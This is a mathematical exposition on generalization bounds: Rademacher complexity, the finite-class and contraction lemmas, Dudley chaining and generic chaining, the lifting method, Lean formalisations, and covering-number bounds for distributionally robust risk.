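The factor 2 cannot be improved in general. For the class of all 0–1 functions and a continuous $P$, the memoriser makes $\Phi=1$ for every sample, and $2\mathfrak R_n(F)$ is also 1.

A lower bound comes from running the argument backwards, after centring each function by subtracting its risk. Write $\mathfrak R_n^{\pm}(F)$ for the complexity with absolute values around the sum. Replacing each risk by a ghost average and then removing the signs gives

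$$E\sup_{f\in F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\tau_i\big(f(Z_i)-R(P,f)\big)\Big|\le E\sup_{f\in F}\big|R(P_n,f)-R(P_n',f)\big|\le2E[D_n],$$

where $P_n'$ is the empirical distribution of the ghost sample. Undoing the centring costs at most $M\,E|\frac1n\sum\tau_i|\le M/\sqrt n$, and hence

$$E[D_n]\ge\tfrac12\mathfrak R_n^{\pm}(F)-\frac{M}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Some subtraction of this kind is unavoidable, because if $F$ contains only the constant function $M$, then $D_n=0$ but $\mathfrak R_n^{\pm}(F)$ is about $0.8M/\sqrt n$. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give the same lower bound with a slightly larger subtracted term, and conclude that sample averages converge uniformly exactly when the complexity tends to zero.

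Papers define Rademacher complexity differently, so the constants in their bounds may not be directly comparable. Bartlett and Mendelson use absolute values and include the factor 2 in the complexity, so their risk bound has no 2 in front of it. The version with absolute values is at least as large as the version without, and at most twice the version without plus $M/\sqrt n$.

### Finite classes

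Suppose $F$ has $N$ members, and let $X_j=\frac1n\sum_i\tau_if_j(Z_i)$. Once the sample is fixed, only the signs are random. Each sign satisfies $E[e^{\lambda\tau a}]=\cosh(\lambda a)\le e^{\lambda^2a^2/2}$, so with $v=M^2/n$,

$$e^{\lambda E[\max_jX_j]}\le E\Big[\sum_je^{\lambda X_j}\Big]\le Ne^{\lambda^2v/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $E[\max_jX_j]\le\ln N/\lambda+\lambda v/2$, and the best $\lambda$ yields the finite-class lemma, often called Massart's lemma:

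$$\mathfrak R_n(F)\le M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}.$$

Subtracting $M/2$ from every function leaves the complexity unchanged and halves the largest absolute value, so the bound improves to $M\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$. If the definition takes the absolute value of the sum, we must apply the lemma to each function and its negative, so $N$ becomes $2N$. *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) has a version of this kind, with the constant 2 in place of $\sqrt2$.

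For a million arbitrary models and $n=10{,}000$, the improved lemma gives $D_n\le0.066$, while the plain union bound gave 0.030. Symmetrisation makes the bound about twice as large here, but it allows $N$ to count only the patterns on the observed sample. The proof also works if $M$ is replaced by the largest root-mean-square value of any function on the sample, so functions that are small on the data contribute little even if they are large elsewhere.

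### Lipschitz losses

A loss usually has the form $f(z)=\ell(g(x),y)$, where $g$ is a predictor from a class $G$. The contraction inequality removes $\ell$ from the calculation. For a fixed sample, let $h_i(s)=\ell(s,y_i)$ be the loss at the $i$-th point as a function of the predicted value, and suppose that each $h_i$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$. Then

$$E\sup_{g\in G}\sum_i\tau_ih_i(g(x_i))\le L\,E\sup_{g\in G}\sum_i\tau_ig(x_i),$$

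and so $\mathfrak R_n(F)\le L\,\mathfrak R_n(G)$. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, traces the inequality to Ledoux and Talagrand, whose version has absolute values and needs an extra factor of 2, and credits Meir and Zhang with a simple proof of the version here.

That proof replaces one loss at a time. Fix all signs except $\tau_1$, and let $A(g)$ be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the two values of $\tau_1$ gives

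$$\begin{aligned}E_{\tau_1}\sup_g\big[A(g)+\tau_1h_1(g(x_1))\big]&=\tfrac12\sup_{g,g'}\big[A(g)+A(g')+h_1(g(x_1))-h_1(g'(x_1))\big]\\&\le\tfrac12\sup_{g,g'}\big[A(g)+A(g')+L|g(x_1)-g'(x_1)|\big].\end{aligned}$$

Exchanging $g$ and $g'$ doesn't change $A(g)+A(g')$, so we can drop the absolute value. This leaves the average over $\tau_1$ of $\sup_g[A(g)+\tau_1Lg(x_1)]$. Repeating the step for the other points completes the proof.

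The functions $h_i$ may differ from point to point, but the $i$-th term may depend on the predictor only through its value at $x_i$. Precisely, if $\psi_i(g)$ is the $i$-th term, the proof needs

$$|\psi_i(g)-\psi_i(g')|\le L\,|g(x_i)-g'(x_i)|\quad\text{for all }g,g'\in G.$$

Two predictors that agree at $x_i$ must therefore have the same $i$-th term. Suppose instead that $\psi_i(g)=g(x_i')$ for a neighbouring point $x_i'$ outside the sample, and that $G$ contains every 0–1 function that vanishes on the sample. The complexity of $G$ on the sample is 0, but the terms $\psi_i$ can take any pattern of 0s and 1s, so their complexity is 1/2. Robust losses can fail the condition in the same way, because an adversary who moves $x_i$ makes the loss depend on the predictor's values at other points.

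The condition also fails for a classifier that outputs $K$ scores, since its loss depends on a vector. Maurer proves a substitute with the constant $\sqrt2L$ and a separate random sign for every score at every point. He also shows that the more natural extension, with one sign per point, is false. In his counterexample, the left-hand side of the inequality is at least $n/2$, and the right-hand side is at most a constant times $\sqrt n$.

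### Linear predictors

Let $G$ contain the predictors $g_\theta(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with $\|\theta\|\le a$, and suppose that every input satisfies $\|x\|\le b$. For given signs, the best $\theta$ points in the direction of $\sum\tau_ix_i$, so

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(G)=\frac an\,E\Big\|\sum_i\tau_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac an\sqrt{E\Big\|\sum_i\tau_ix_i\Big\|^2}=\frac an\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{ab}{\sqrt n}.$$

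The cross terms $\tau_i\tau_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ vanish in expectation because the signs are independent. The first inequality loses at most a factor of $\sqrt2$, by Khintchine's inequality.

For a 1-Lipschitz loss in $[0,1]$ with $ab=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, contraction gives $\mathfrak R_n(F)\le0.01$, and the gap between risk and sample loss is at most $0.020+0.012=0.032$ for every $\theta$ at once. The ramp loss is one example. It is 1 when the margin $y\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is at most 0, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to 1, and stays at 0 beyond. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so the probability of a mistake is at most the average ramp loss on the sample plus 0.032. A steeper ramp that reaches 0 at a margin of 0.1 follows the 0–1 loss more closely, but its Lipschitz constant is 10, so the bound on the gap grows to 0.212.

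The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. The earlier class of averages of ten terms $\theta_iz_i$ also has norm product 1, since its weight vector $\theta/10$ has length at most $\sqrt{10}/10$ and its inputs have length at most $\sqrt{10}$. The bound on $D_n$ is 0.034, compared with 0.058 from the best grid.

When the absolute values of the weights sum to at most $a$ and every input coordinate is at most $b$ in absolute value, the finite-class lemma applies again. A linear function of $\theta$ is largest at a corner of the set of allowed weights, and this set has $2d$ corners in $d$ dimensions, so the complexity is at most $ab\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$. With $ab=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, this bound is 0.039 for a thousand features and 0.054 for a million.

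## How does chaining turn covering numbers into a bound?

For linear predictors, we could directly calculate the best match to the random signs. We can't do this for most classes, but their covering numbers are often easy to bound. The quickest way to use a cover is to combine it with the finite-class lemma.

### One cover at one scale

Fix the sample and take a cover of $F$ at scale $u$ whose functions have values in $[0,M]$. As in the earlier bound on $D_n$ from a single cover, replacing $f$ by a nearby function in the cover changes its average by at most $u$. The finite-class lemma now takes the place of the union bound, and hence

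$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)\le u+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(u)}{n}}.$$

The second term is too large when $u$ is small. It would be the same if the $N(u)$ functions were unrelated, but in a fine cover most functions have close neighbours. If two functions differ by 0.01 at every sample point, the difference between their signed averages has a standard deviation of only $0.01/\sqrt n$, so one average nearly determines the other. Chaining uses this by applying the lemma to differences between neighbours at many scales.

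### Linking covers at halving scales

Since the finite-class lemma needs only a limit on the functions' root-mean-square values on the sample, chaining measures distance by

$$\|f-f'\|_n=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(Z_i)-f'(Z_i)\big)^2}.$$

This distance is never larger than the sup-norm distance, so a sup-norm cover also works. Below, $N(u)$ can be the covering number in either distance.

Let $c$ be the largest value of $\|f\|_n$ in the class, which is at most $M$, and let $u_j=c/2^j$. For each $j\ge1$, let $T_j$ be a smallest cover at scale $u_j$, and let $T_0$ contain only the zero function. Write $\pi_jf$ for the member of $T_j$ closest to $f$. For any number of levels $J$,

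$$f=\sum_{j=1}^J(\pi_jf-\pi_{j-1}f)+(f-\pi_Jf).$$

The sum telescopes, leaving only the last approximation. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can bound each part separately.

The remainder $f-\pi_Jf$ has root-mean-square size at most $u_J$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its signed average is also at most $u_J$.

At level $j$, the triangle inequality limits the length of a link:

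$$\|\pi_jf-\pi_{j-1}f\|_n\le u_j+u_{j-1}=3u_j.$$

Although $F$ may be infinite, there are at most $N(u_j)N(u_{j-1})\le N(u_j)^2$ different links. The finite-class lemma bounds their expected largest signed average by

$$3u_j\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(u_j)^2}{n}}=6u_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u_j)}{n}}.$$

To turn the sum over levels into an integral, write $u_j=2(u_j-u_{j+1})$. The bound for level $j$ is then $12/\sqrt n$ times the area of a rectangle with base from $u_{j+1}$ to $u_j$ and height $\sqrt{\ln N(u_j)}$. Covering numbers grow as the scale shrinks, so the rectangle lies below the curve $\sqrt{\ln N(u)}$. Adding the levels gives

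$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)\le u_J+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_{u_{J+1}}^{c/2}\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\,du.$$

As $J$ goes to infinity, the first term vanishes and the integral is at most the entropy integral $C(F)=\int_0^M\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\,du$. The resulting bound, $12\,C(F)/\sqrt n$, is named after Richard Dudley, who published an integral of this kind for Gaussian processes in 1967.

For some classes the integral diverges at zero. The remedy is to stop the chain early. Given $\varepsilon<c/4$, let $J$ be the last level with $u_J>2\varepsilon$. Then $u_J\le4\varepsilon$ and $u_{J+1}>\varepsilon$, so

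$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)\le4\varepsilon+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\varepsilon^{c/2}\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\,du,$$

and we may choose the best $\varepsilon$. The *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* proves this truncated version in the same way, and *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) applies it to classes of networks with the same constants.

Symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality then carry the bound over to the uniform deviation. With sup-norm covering numbers, which do not depend on the sample, we have with probability at least $1-\delta$

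$$D_n\le8\varepsilon+\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_\varepsilon^{M/2}\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\,du+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

### Classes with $d$ parameters

Suppose each model has a parameter vector $\theta$ in the unit ball of $\mathbb R^d$. Suppose also that its loss at any point lies in $[0,1]$ and changes by at most $\|\theta-\theta'\|$ when $\theta$ is replaced by $\theta'$. Then a cover of the ball is also a sup-norm cover of the losses. The ball has a cover of at most $(1+2/u)^d$ points at scale $u$, so $\ln N(u)\le d\ln(3/u)$ for $u\le1$. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) checked the bound on the ball's cover, a standard fact, in Lean in *AI4SLT*.

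A single cover at scale $1/\sqrt n$ gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)\le\frac1{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(3\sqrt n)}{n}},$$

which exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$ by a factor that grows with $\ln n$. No other scale removes the logarithm, because a coarser cover leaves a larger approximation error.

For chaining, substitute $u=3e^{-t^2}$ in the entropy integral:

$$\int_0^1\sqrt{d\ln(3/u)}\,du=6\sqrt d\int_{\sqrt{\ln3}}^\infty t^2e^{-t^2}\,dt\approx1.42\sqrt d.$$

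The result does not depend on $n$, so the complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. The fine covers are large, but their links are so short that they add little to the sum over levels. The covers at scales 1/2 and 1/4 contribute more than two thirds of the total.

The integral needs to run only to $c/2=1/2$, which reduces it to $0.82\sqrt d$ and the chaining bound to $9.9\sqrt{d/n}$. This constant is still large, so for $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$ the chaining bound is 0.313, while the best single cover gives 0.117. Chaining gives the smaller bound only above about $10^{40}$ examples.

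Much of the constant 12 comes from counting more links than we need. If the covers consist of members of $F$, we can approximate $f$ in the finest cover, link that approximation to its nearest neighbour in the next coarser cover, and so on. Each function in $T_j$ then has a single link, of length at most $u_{j-1}=2u_j$. Using $N(u_j)$ links instead of $N(u_j)^2$ lowers the constant from 12 to $4\sqrt2\approx5.7$ and the crossing point to about 20 million examples.

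The scales don't have to halve either. If we use the same links with covers at scales 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the finite-class lemma gives 0.082 for the first cover, 0.011 for the links to the second and 0.001 for the links to the third. The remainder adds another 0.001.

| Method, for $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$ | Bound on the complexity |
|---|---|
| Best single cover | 0.117 |
| Dudley's integral with constant 12 | 0.313 |
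| Dudley's integral with constant 5.7 | 0.147 |
| Chain through scales 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.095 |

So chaining helps at ordinary sample sizes, although the convenient formula hides it.

The same argument works for binary classes. David Haussler proved in 1995 that, for every sample, a class of VC dimension $d$ has a cover of radius $u$ in the distance $\|\cdot\|_n$ with at most $e(d+1)(2e/u^2)^d$ functions. The entropy integral is again of order $\sqrt d$, so chaining removes the extra logarithm of the sample size from the bound for VC classes.

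### Richer classes

Many classes have no fixed number of parameters, and their covering numbers $N(u)$ grow much faster as $u$ shrinks. Suppose $\ln N(u)$ is of order $u^{-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma>0$. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the scale in the fat-shattering dimension.) A single cover then gives a bound of order $u+u^{-\gamma/2}/\sqrt n$. The two terms balance at $u=n^{-1/(2+\gamma)}$, and the bound is then of the same order.

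Chaining has three regimes. For $\gamma<2$,

$$\int_0^1u^{-\gamma/2}\,du=\frac2{2-\gamma},$$

so the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, as for a class with finitely many parameters. At $\gamma=2$ the integral from $\varepsilon$ to 1 is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ gives a rate of $\ln n/\sqrt n$. For $\gamma>2$ the fine levels dominate. The integral is then of order $\varepsilon^{1-\gamma/2}$, and balancing $\varepsilon$ against $\varepsilon^{1-\gamma/2}/\sqrt n$ gives $\varepsilon=n^{-1/\gamma}$, which is again the rate.

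| Exponent $\gamma$ | Single cover, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ | Chaining, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/3}=0.01$ | $n^{-1/2}=0.001$ |
| 2 | $n^{-1/4}=0.032$ | $\ln\sqrt n/\sqrt n=0.007$ |
| 3 | $n^{-1/5}=0.063$ | $n^{-1/3}=0.01$ |
| 4 | $n^{-1/6}=0.1$ | $n^{-1/4}=0.032$ |

The table omits constants, which are again smaller for the single cover. With constants included, the bounds at a million examples are 0.024 and 0.017 for $\gamma=1$, $\ln N(u)=1/u$ and $M=1$.

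Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, works out the case of increasing functions. To approximate one at scale $u$, it is enough to record at which of the $n$ sample points it crosses each of about $1/u$ levels, so $\ln N(u)$ is at most of order $\ln n/u$. A single cover then gives a rate of $(\ln n/n)^{1/3}$, and chaining gives $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. The factor $\sqrt{\ln n}$ in the chaining rate appears because this bound on $N(u)$ is crude. An increasing function with values in $[0,1]$ is a weighted average of thresholds, and an average cannot match the random signs better than the best threshold, so the complexity is the same as for thresholds, about $0.8/\sqrt n$.

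Lipschitz functions are an example of how large exponents arise. In *Random Processes*, Chen and Shin (2022) cover the 1-Lipschitz functions on $[0,1]$ by step functions with steps of width $u$. This gives $\ln N(u)\le(1/u)\ln(1/u)$, so the entropy integral is finite and the uniform deviation over this class shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ on average. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, this deviation equals the Wasserstein distance between $P_n$ and $P$, which therefore shrinks at the same rate.

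On the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, a Lipschitz function can vary independently on about $u^{-d}$ small cells, so the exponent is $\gamma=d$. For $d>2$, chaining gives a bound of order $n^{-1/d}$. A Wasserstein ball around the sample needs a radius of the same order to keep containing $P$.

No method can improve this rate. Let $P$ be uniform on the cube, and let $f(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to the nearest sample point, measured by the largest coordinate difference. This function is 1-Lipschitz and has a sample average of zero. The points within $r$ of the sample fill a volume of at most $n(2r)^d$, which is one half for $r=\frac12(2n)^{-1/d}$. At least half of the cube is therefore at least $r$ from the sample, so the risk of $f$ is at least $\frac14(2n)^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, the uniform deviation is at least 0.093 for every sample of 10,000 points and at least 0.059 for every sample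 of a million.

### How tight is the integral?

The theory of lower bounds is cleanest when independent standard normal variables $g_i$ replace the random signs. Sudakov's inequality states that

$$E\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ng_if(Z_i)\ge\frac a{\sqrt n}\,\sup_{u>0}u\sqrt{\ln N(u)}$$

for a universal constant $a>0$, where $N(u)$ is the covering number in the distance $\|\cdot\|_n$. Dudley's upper bound also holds for normal variables, with a different constant. Chen and Shin compare the two in a picture: Dudley's bound is the area under the curve $\sqrt{\ln N(u)}$, and Sudakov's is the largest rectangle that fits under it.

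If $\ln N(u)=u^{-\gamma}$ for $u\le1$, the largest rectangle under the curve $\sqrt{\ln N(u)}$ has area 1, while the total area under the curve is $2/(2-\gamma)$, which is 2 for $\gamma=1$ and 20 for $\gamma=1.9$. In general, if the largest rectangle has area $S$, the curve lies below $S/u$, so the integral from $\varepsilon$ to $c$ is at most $\ln(c/\varepsilon)$ times $S$.

The entropy integral can, however, exceed the expected maximum by an unbounded factor. Let $X_0=0$ and $X_k=g_k/\sqrt{1+\ln k}$ for $k=1,\dots,m$, where the $g_k$ are independent standard normal variables, and let the distance between two of the $X_k$ be the standard deviation of their difference. The largest of $g_1,\dots,g_k$ grows like $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, so the denominators keep the expected maximum of the $X_k$ bounded however large $m$ is. About $e^{1/u^2}$ of the $X_k$ have standard deviation above $u$, and any two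 of these are more than $u$ apart. Hence $\sqrt{\ln N(u)}$ is about $1/u$ until $u$ falls to $1/\sqrt{\ln m}$, and the entropy integral grows like $\frac12\ln\ln m$. Sudakov's bound stays constant, which is the right order.

Dudley's argument takes the worst function at each scale separately and then adds up the scales. No single variable $X_k$ is bad at every scale, because one with a large $k$ is close to zero. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining therefore takes the supremum after the sum:

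$$\gamma_2(F)=\inf_{(T_k)}\,\sup_{f\in F}\,\sum_{k=0}^\infty2^{k/2}\,\mathrm{dist}(f,T_k).$$

The infimum is over all sequences of finite sets in which $T_0$ has one member and $T_k$ has at most $2^{2^k}$. The name $\gamma_2$ is standard and unrelated to the exponent $\gamma$. The weight $2^{k/2}$ is, up to a constant factor, the square root of the logarithm of the maximum size of $T_k$, as in the finite-class lemma.

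In the example, let $T_0$ contain only $X_0$, and let $T_k$ contain $X_0$ and the first $2^{2^k}-1$ other variables. Apart from the $k=0$ term, the sum for $X_j$ has non-zero terms only while $2^k\le\log_2j$. These terms form a geometric series that totals at most $3.5\sqrt{\log_2j}$ times the distance $1/\sqrt{1+\ln j}$ from $X_j$ to $X_0$. This is below 4.3 for every $j$, so $\gamma_2$ stays bounded.

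Generic chaining gives an upper bound for normal variables and for random signs. For normal variables, Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem gives a matching lower bound, so $\gamma_2$ is exact up to a universal constant. However, Chen and Shin note that $\gamma_2$ is usually harder to compute than the entropy integral.

With random signs even Sudakov's inequality fails. Suppose $F$ contains $n$ functions, each with loss 1 at its own sample point and 0 at the others. With normal variables the largest average is $\max_ig_i/n$, and for $n=10{,}000$ the expected maximum of the $g_i$ is about 3.85. A sign never exceeds 1. Bednorz, Martynek and Meller (2026), in *A short proof of the Bernoulli decomposition theorem*, use the correct version. If $m$ functions are at least $u$ apart in $\|\cdot\|_n$ and differ by at most $\beta$ at any sample point, the complexity is at least a constant times

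$$\min\Big\{u\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}n},\ \frac{u^2}\beta\Big\}.$$

For the $n$ functions above, $u^2=2/n$ and $\beta=1$, so the second term is the smaller one and gives the right order, $1/n$.

The Rademacher complexity also has a description that is exact up to a universal constant. It is the smallest possible sum, over all ways of splitting each $f$ into $f=g+h$, of the largest average absolute value of $g$ on the sample and $1/\sqrt n$ times $\gamma_2$ of the functions $h$. Talagrand conjectured this in 1994, and Bednorz and Latała proved it two decades later in a technically difficult paper. Three new proofs appeared in 2026. Bednorz and colleagues simplified the original construction. Liu and Zadik (2026), in *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem*, related the supremum to the error in estimating a point from observations with heavy-tailed Cauchy noise, and they report that an internal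 OpenAI model produced an independent proof.

### The lifting method

Xavier Fernique proved in the 1970s that Dudley's integral has the right order for stationary Gaussian processes, which are families of normal variables in which a distance-preserving symmetry can carry any member to any other. *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (Liu, 2025) uses this result for processes that are not stationary, such as the variables $X_k$.

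Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution on the index set with rational probabilities, and take $m$ independent copies of the process. Define a new process on the sequences of $m$ indices in which every index occurs exactly as often as $\mu$ prescribes. Its value at a sequence is the sum of the values at the sequence's indices, with the $i$-th value taken from the $i$-th copy. Reordering the copies turns any sequence into any other, so the new process is stationary and Dudley's integral gives the right order for its expected supremum.

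It remains to translate the result back as $m$ grows. The expected maximum, divided by $m$, tends to $w(\mu)$, the largest possible expectation of $X_Z$ when the random index $Z$ has distribution $\mu$ but may depend on the process. The logarithm of the covering number, also divided by $m$, is comparable to an information quantity $i_\mu(\sigma)$. This is the smallest mutual information between $Z$ and another index $\hat Z$ with the same distribution, subject to a root-mean-square distance of at most $\sigma$ between them. (Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other.) Liu thus proves that, for Gaussian processes and up to universal constants,

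$$w(\mu)\asymp\int_0^\infty\sqrt{i_\mu(\sigma)}\,d\sigma.$$

The upper bound also holds for random signs. Up to constants, it is never worse than Dudley's bound, because the mutual information between $Z$ and the nearest member of a cover at scale $\sigma$ is at most $\ln N(\sigma)$. Optimising over $\mu$ gives a new proof of the majorizing measure theorem.

The integral depends on where the learner's choice tends to fall, which helps with ERM because ERM usually picks a model near the best one. Older proofs cut the class into shells around the best model and bound each shell separately. Liu avoids this step when estimating an unknown mean that lies in a Sobolev ellipsoid (a smooth infinite-dimensional set) with smoothness $\beta>1/2$, or in the image of such an ellipsoid under a 1-Lipschitz map. In both cases, the expected squared error of ERM is at most of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$.

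Here $\ln N(u)$ is of order $u^{-1/\beta}$, so $\gamma=1/\beta$ approaches the critical value 2 as $\beta$ falls to 1/2. Applying Dudley's integral near the best model gives a coefficient that grows like $1/(2\beta-1)$, while lifting gives one that grows like $1/\sqrt{2\beta-1}$. At $\beta=0.55$ these factors are 10 and 3.2. Both methods give the same rate in $n$, and Liu notes that classical arguments that compare with normal variables can also recover the smaller coefficient.

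### Machine-checked versions

Sonoda and colleagues formalised chaining in Lean, as well as the symmetrisation argument discussed earlier. Their theorem is the truncated bound above, with the constants 4 and 12 and the upper limit $c/2$, and it holds for any sample on which the class has a finite cover at every scale. It applies to the complexity without absolute values, because the links in the chain bound signed sums in one direction only.

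Zhang and colleagues proved a different form in Lean. Their theorem covers sub-Gaussian processes, which are families of random variables where the difference between any two has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation $s$ times the distance between their indices. The expected supremum is at most $12\sqrt2\,s$ times the entropy integral from 0 to the diameter of the index set. The theorem assumes that the process is continuous and the integral is finite, so it does not cover classes with $\gamma\ge2$, but it applies directly to regression with normal noise. For least squares with a design matrix of rank $r$ and noise variance $s^2$, they derived an error of order $s^2r/n$, without a logarithm.

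Humans planned these proofs and supervised an AI agent, Claude Code, for about 500 hours while it wrote most of the formal steps. They found three false statements that the agent's repeated checks had missed. One of these statements used a rectangle to bound the integral of a function that was not monotone. In Dudley's proof, the comparison between rectangles and the integral is valid only because $N(u)$ never increases with $u$.

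## Does a cover of the ordinary losses also cover the robust ones?

Union bounds and chaining both start from a cover, and in robust learning they have to control the robust risk. A sup-norm cover of the loss class $F$ works for this without any change, even though the worst distribution can differ from model to model. Most other covers of $F$ do not work unchanged.

### Two close losses have close robust risks

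Let $A$ be any set of probability distributions and let $f$ and $f'$ be two losses. For every $Q$ in $A$,

$$E_Q[f]=E_Q[f']+E_Q[f-f']\le\sup_{Q'\in A}E_{Q'}[f']+\|f-f'\|_\infty.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $Q$, so it also bounds the supremum of the left-hand side. Exchanging $f$ and $f'$ gives the reverse inequality. When $A$ is the ambiguity set $A_\rho(P)$, the two together are the comparison lemma:

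$$|R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P,f')|\le\|f-f'\|_\infty.$$

The proof needs only that each $Q$ has total probability 1 and that the robust risks of both losses are taken over the same set $A$. The lemma therefore holds for Wasserstein balls, for divergence balls, and for the sets that Birrell and Shen study, where the adversary may both reweight the examples and move them. The bound doesn't depend on the radius. It would fail with any smaller multiple of the sup norm, since adding a constant $u$ to $f$ changes its robust risk by exactly $u$.

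Now let $f_1,\dots,f_N$ be a sup-norm cover of $F$ at scale $u$. Replacing any $f$ in $F$ by the nearest $f_j$ changes both $R_\rho(P,f)$ and $R_\rho(P_n,f)$ by at most $u$. Hence

$$\Delta_n\le2u+\max_j|R_\rho(P,f_j)-R_\rho(P_n,f_j)|.$$

The approximation error is still $2u$ and the number of functions is still $N(u)$, as they were without an adversary. For example, take the five functions that cover the class $z\mapsto\theta z$ at scale 0.1. Every robust risk in that class is within 0.1 of the robust risk of one of these five, for every radius and every kind of ambiguity set on $[0,1]$.

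This is one reason to compute covering numbers in the sup norm. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) bounds them for a common type of neural network and lists adversarial training and shifts in the input distribution among the uses.

The proof also shows that the robust risks of $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most $R_\rho(P,|f-f'|)$, the robust risk of the absolute difference, because $E_Q[f-f']\le E_Q|f-f'|$. The sup norm bounds this quantity from above, but for reweighting there is a tighter bound.

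### The same comparison at a fixed price

For Wasserstein balls the comparison already holds at each single example, before any averaging. Instead of giving the adversary a budget $\rho$, charge a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of distance. The transformed loss is the most that an adversary starting at $z$ can achieve after paying for the move:

$$f_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\{f(z')-\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(z,z')\}.$$

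Staying at $z$ costs nothing, so $f_\lambda\ge f$, and $f_\lambda$ never exceeds $M$.

Prices bound the robust risk for a simple reason. Let $Q$ lie in the Wasserstein ball, and pair $Z$ from $P$ with $Z'$ from $Q$ so that their average distance is at most $\rho$. By the definition of $f_\lambda$, $f(Z')\le f_\lambda(Z)+\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(Z,Z')$, and taking averages gives $E_Q[f]\le\lambda\rho+E_P[f_\lambda]$. The duality theorem of Gao and Kleywegt, which Lee and Raginsky use, states that the best price makes this exact:

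$$R_\rho(P,f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda\rho+E_P[f_\lambda(Z)]\}.$$

It requires $f$ to be upper semicontinuous, which for a loss with jumps means that it takes the higher value at each jump.

For two losses, the price term is the same whichever loss the adversary faces. So $f(z')-\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(z,z')$ is at most $f'(z')-\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(z,z')+\|f-f'\|_\infty$ for every $z'$, and taking suprema gives

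$$|f_\lambda(z)-f'_\lambda(z)|\le\|f-f'\|_\infty\quad\text{for every }z\text{ and every }\lambda\ge0.$$

Lee and Raginsky use this inequality in a proof. Birrell and Shen prove it for general moving costs, including one that is zero up to a fixed distance and infinite beyond it. With that cost, the transformed loss is the largest loss within that distance of $z$, which is the usual objective of adversarial training.

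The losses $0.5z$ and $0.7z$ on $[0,1]$ both grow faster than a transport penalty of 0.4 per unit distance, so the adversary always moves to $z'=1$. At $z=0$ the original losses are equal, but the transformed losses are 0.1 and 0.3. They differ by 0.2, which is the sup-norm distance between the original losses. With a penalty of 1, the adversary never moves, so the transformed losses equal the original ones.

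### Comparing robust risk with nominal risk leaves a floor

A tempting shortcut avoids the comparison of robust risks altogether. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss and a Wasserstein ball, the robust risk lies between the nominal risk and the nominal risk plus $L\rho$. This holds for the centre $P$ and for the centre $P_n$, so

$$|R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P_n,f)|\le|R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)|+L\rho,$$

and therefore $\Delta_n\le D_n+L\rho$. Any bound for ordinary learning then becomes a bound for robust learning in one line.

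The $L\rho$ term does not shrink with more data. For the averages of ten terms $\theta_iz_i$, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 0.316 in the Euclidean distance, the term is 0.032 when $\rho=0.1$. With 10,000 examples the shortcut gives $\Delta_n\le0.058+0.032=0.090$. With a million examples the bound on $D_n$ falls to 0.007, but the bound on $\Delta_n$ falls only to 0.039. The comparison lemma has no such term because it compares two robust risks with the same centre, without replacing either by a nominal risk.

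If a learner ignores the adversary, its excess robust risk may not vanish as $n$ grows. Lee and Raginsky note that the excess robust risk of ordinary ERM is at most its ordinary excess risk plus $L\rho$, and that this bound is useful mainly when $\rho$ and $n$ are both small. The bound is nearly sharp. Suppose that every example is the point 0 in the interval $[0,1]$, and that the class contains only $f_1(z)=z$ and the constant loss $f_0=0.01$. ERM picks $f_1$, whose sample loss is 0. With $\rho=0.1$ the adversary moves all the mass to 0.1, so $f_1$ has robust risk 0.1 and excess robust risk 0.09 for every $n$, while the bound gives 0.1. The robust learner picks $f_0$, which has zero excess robust risk.

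For the robust learner, the floor comes from the shortcut alone. For example, suppose the learner uses linear classifiers with the hinge loss, and the adversary can move the inputs any distance but cannot change the labels. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves that the robust risk on the sample is exactly the ordinary average loss plus $\rho\|\theta\|$, where $\theta$ is the weight vector and the distance is Euclidean. So the gap between robust and nominal risk can be as large as $L\rho$.

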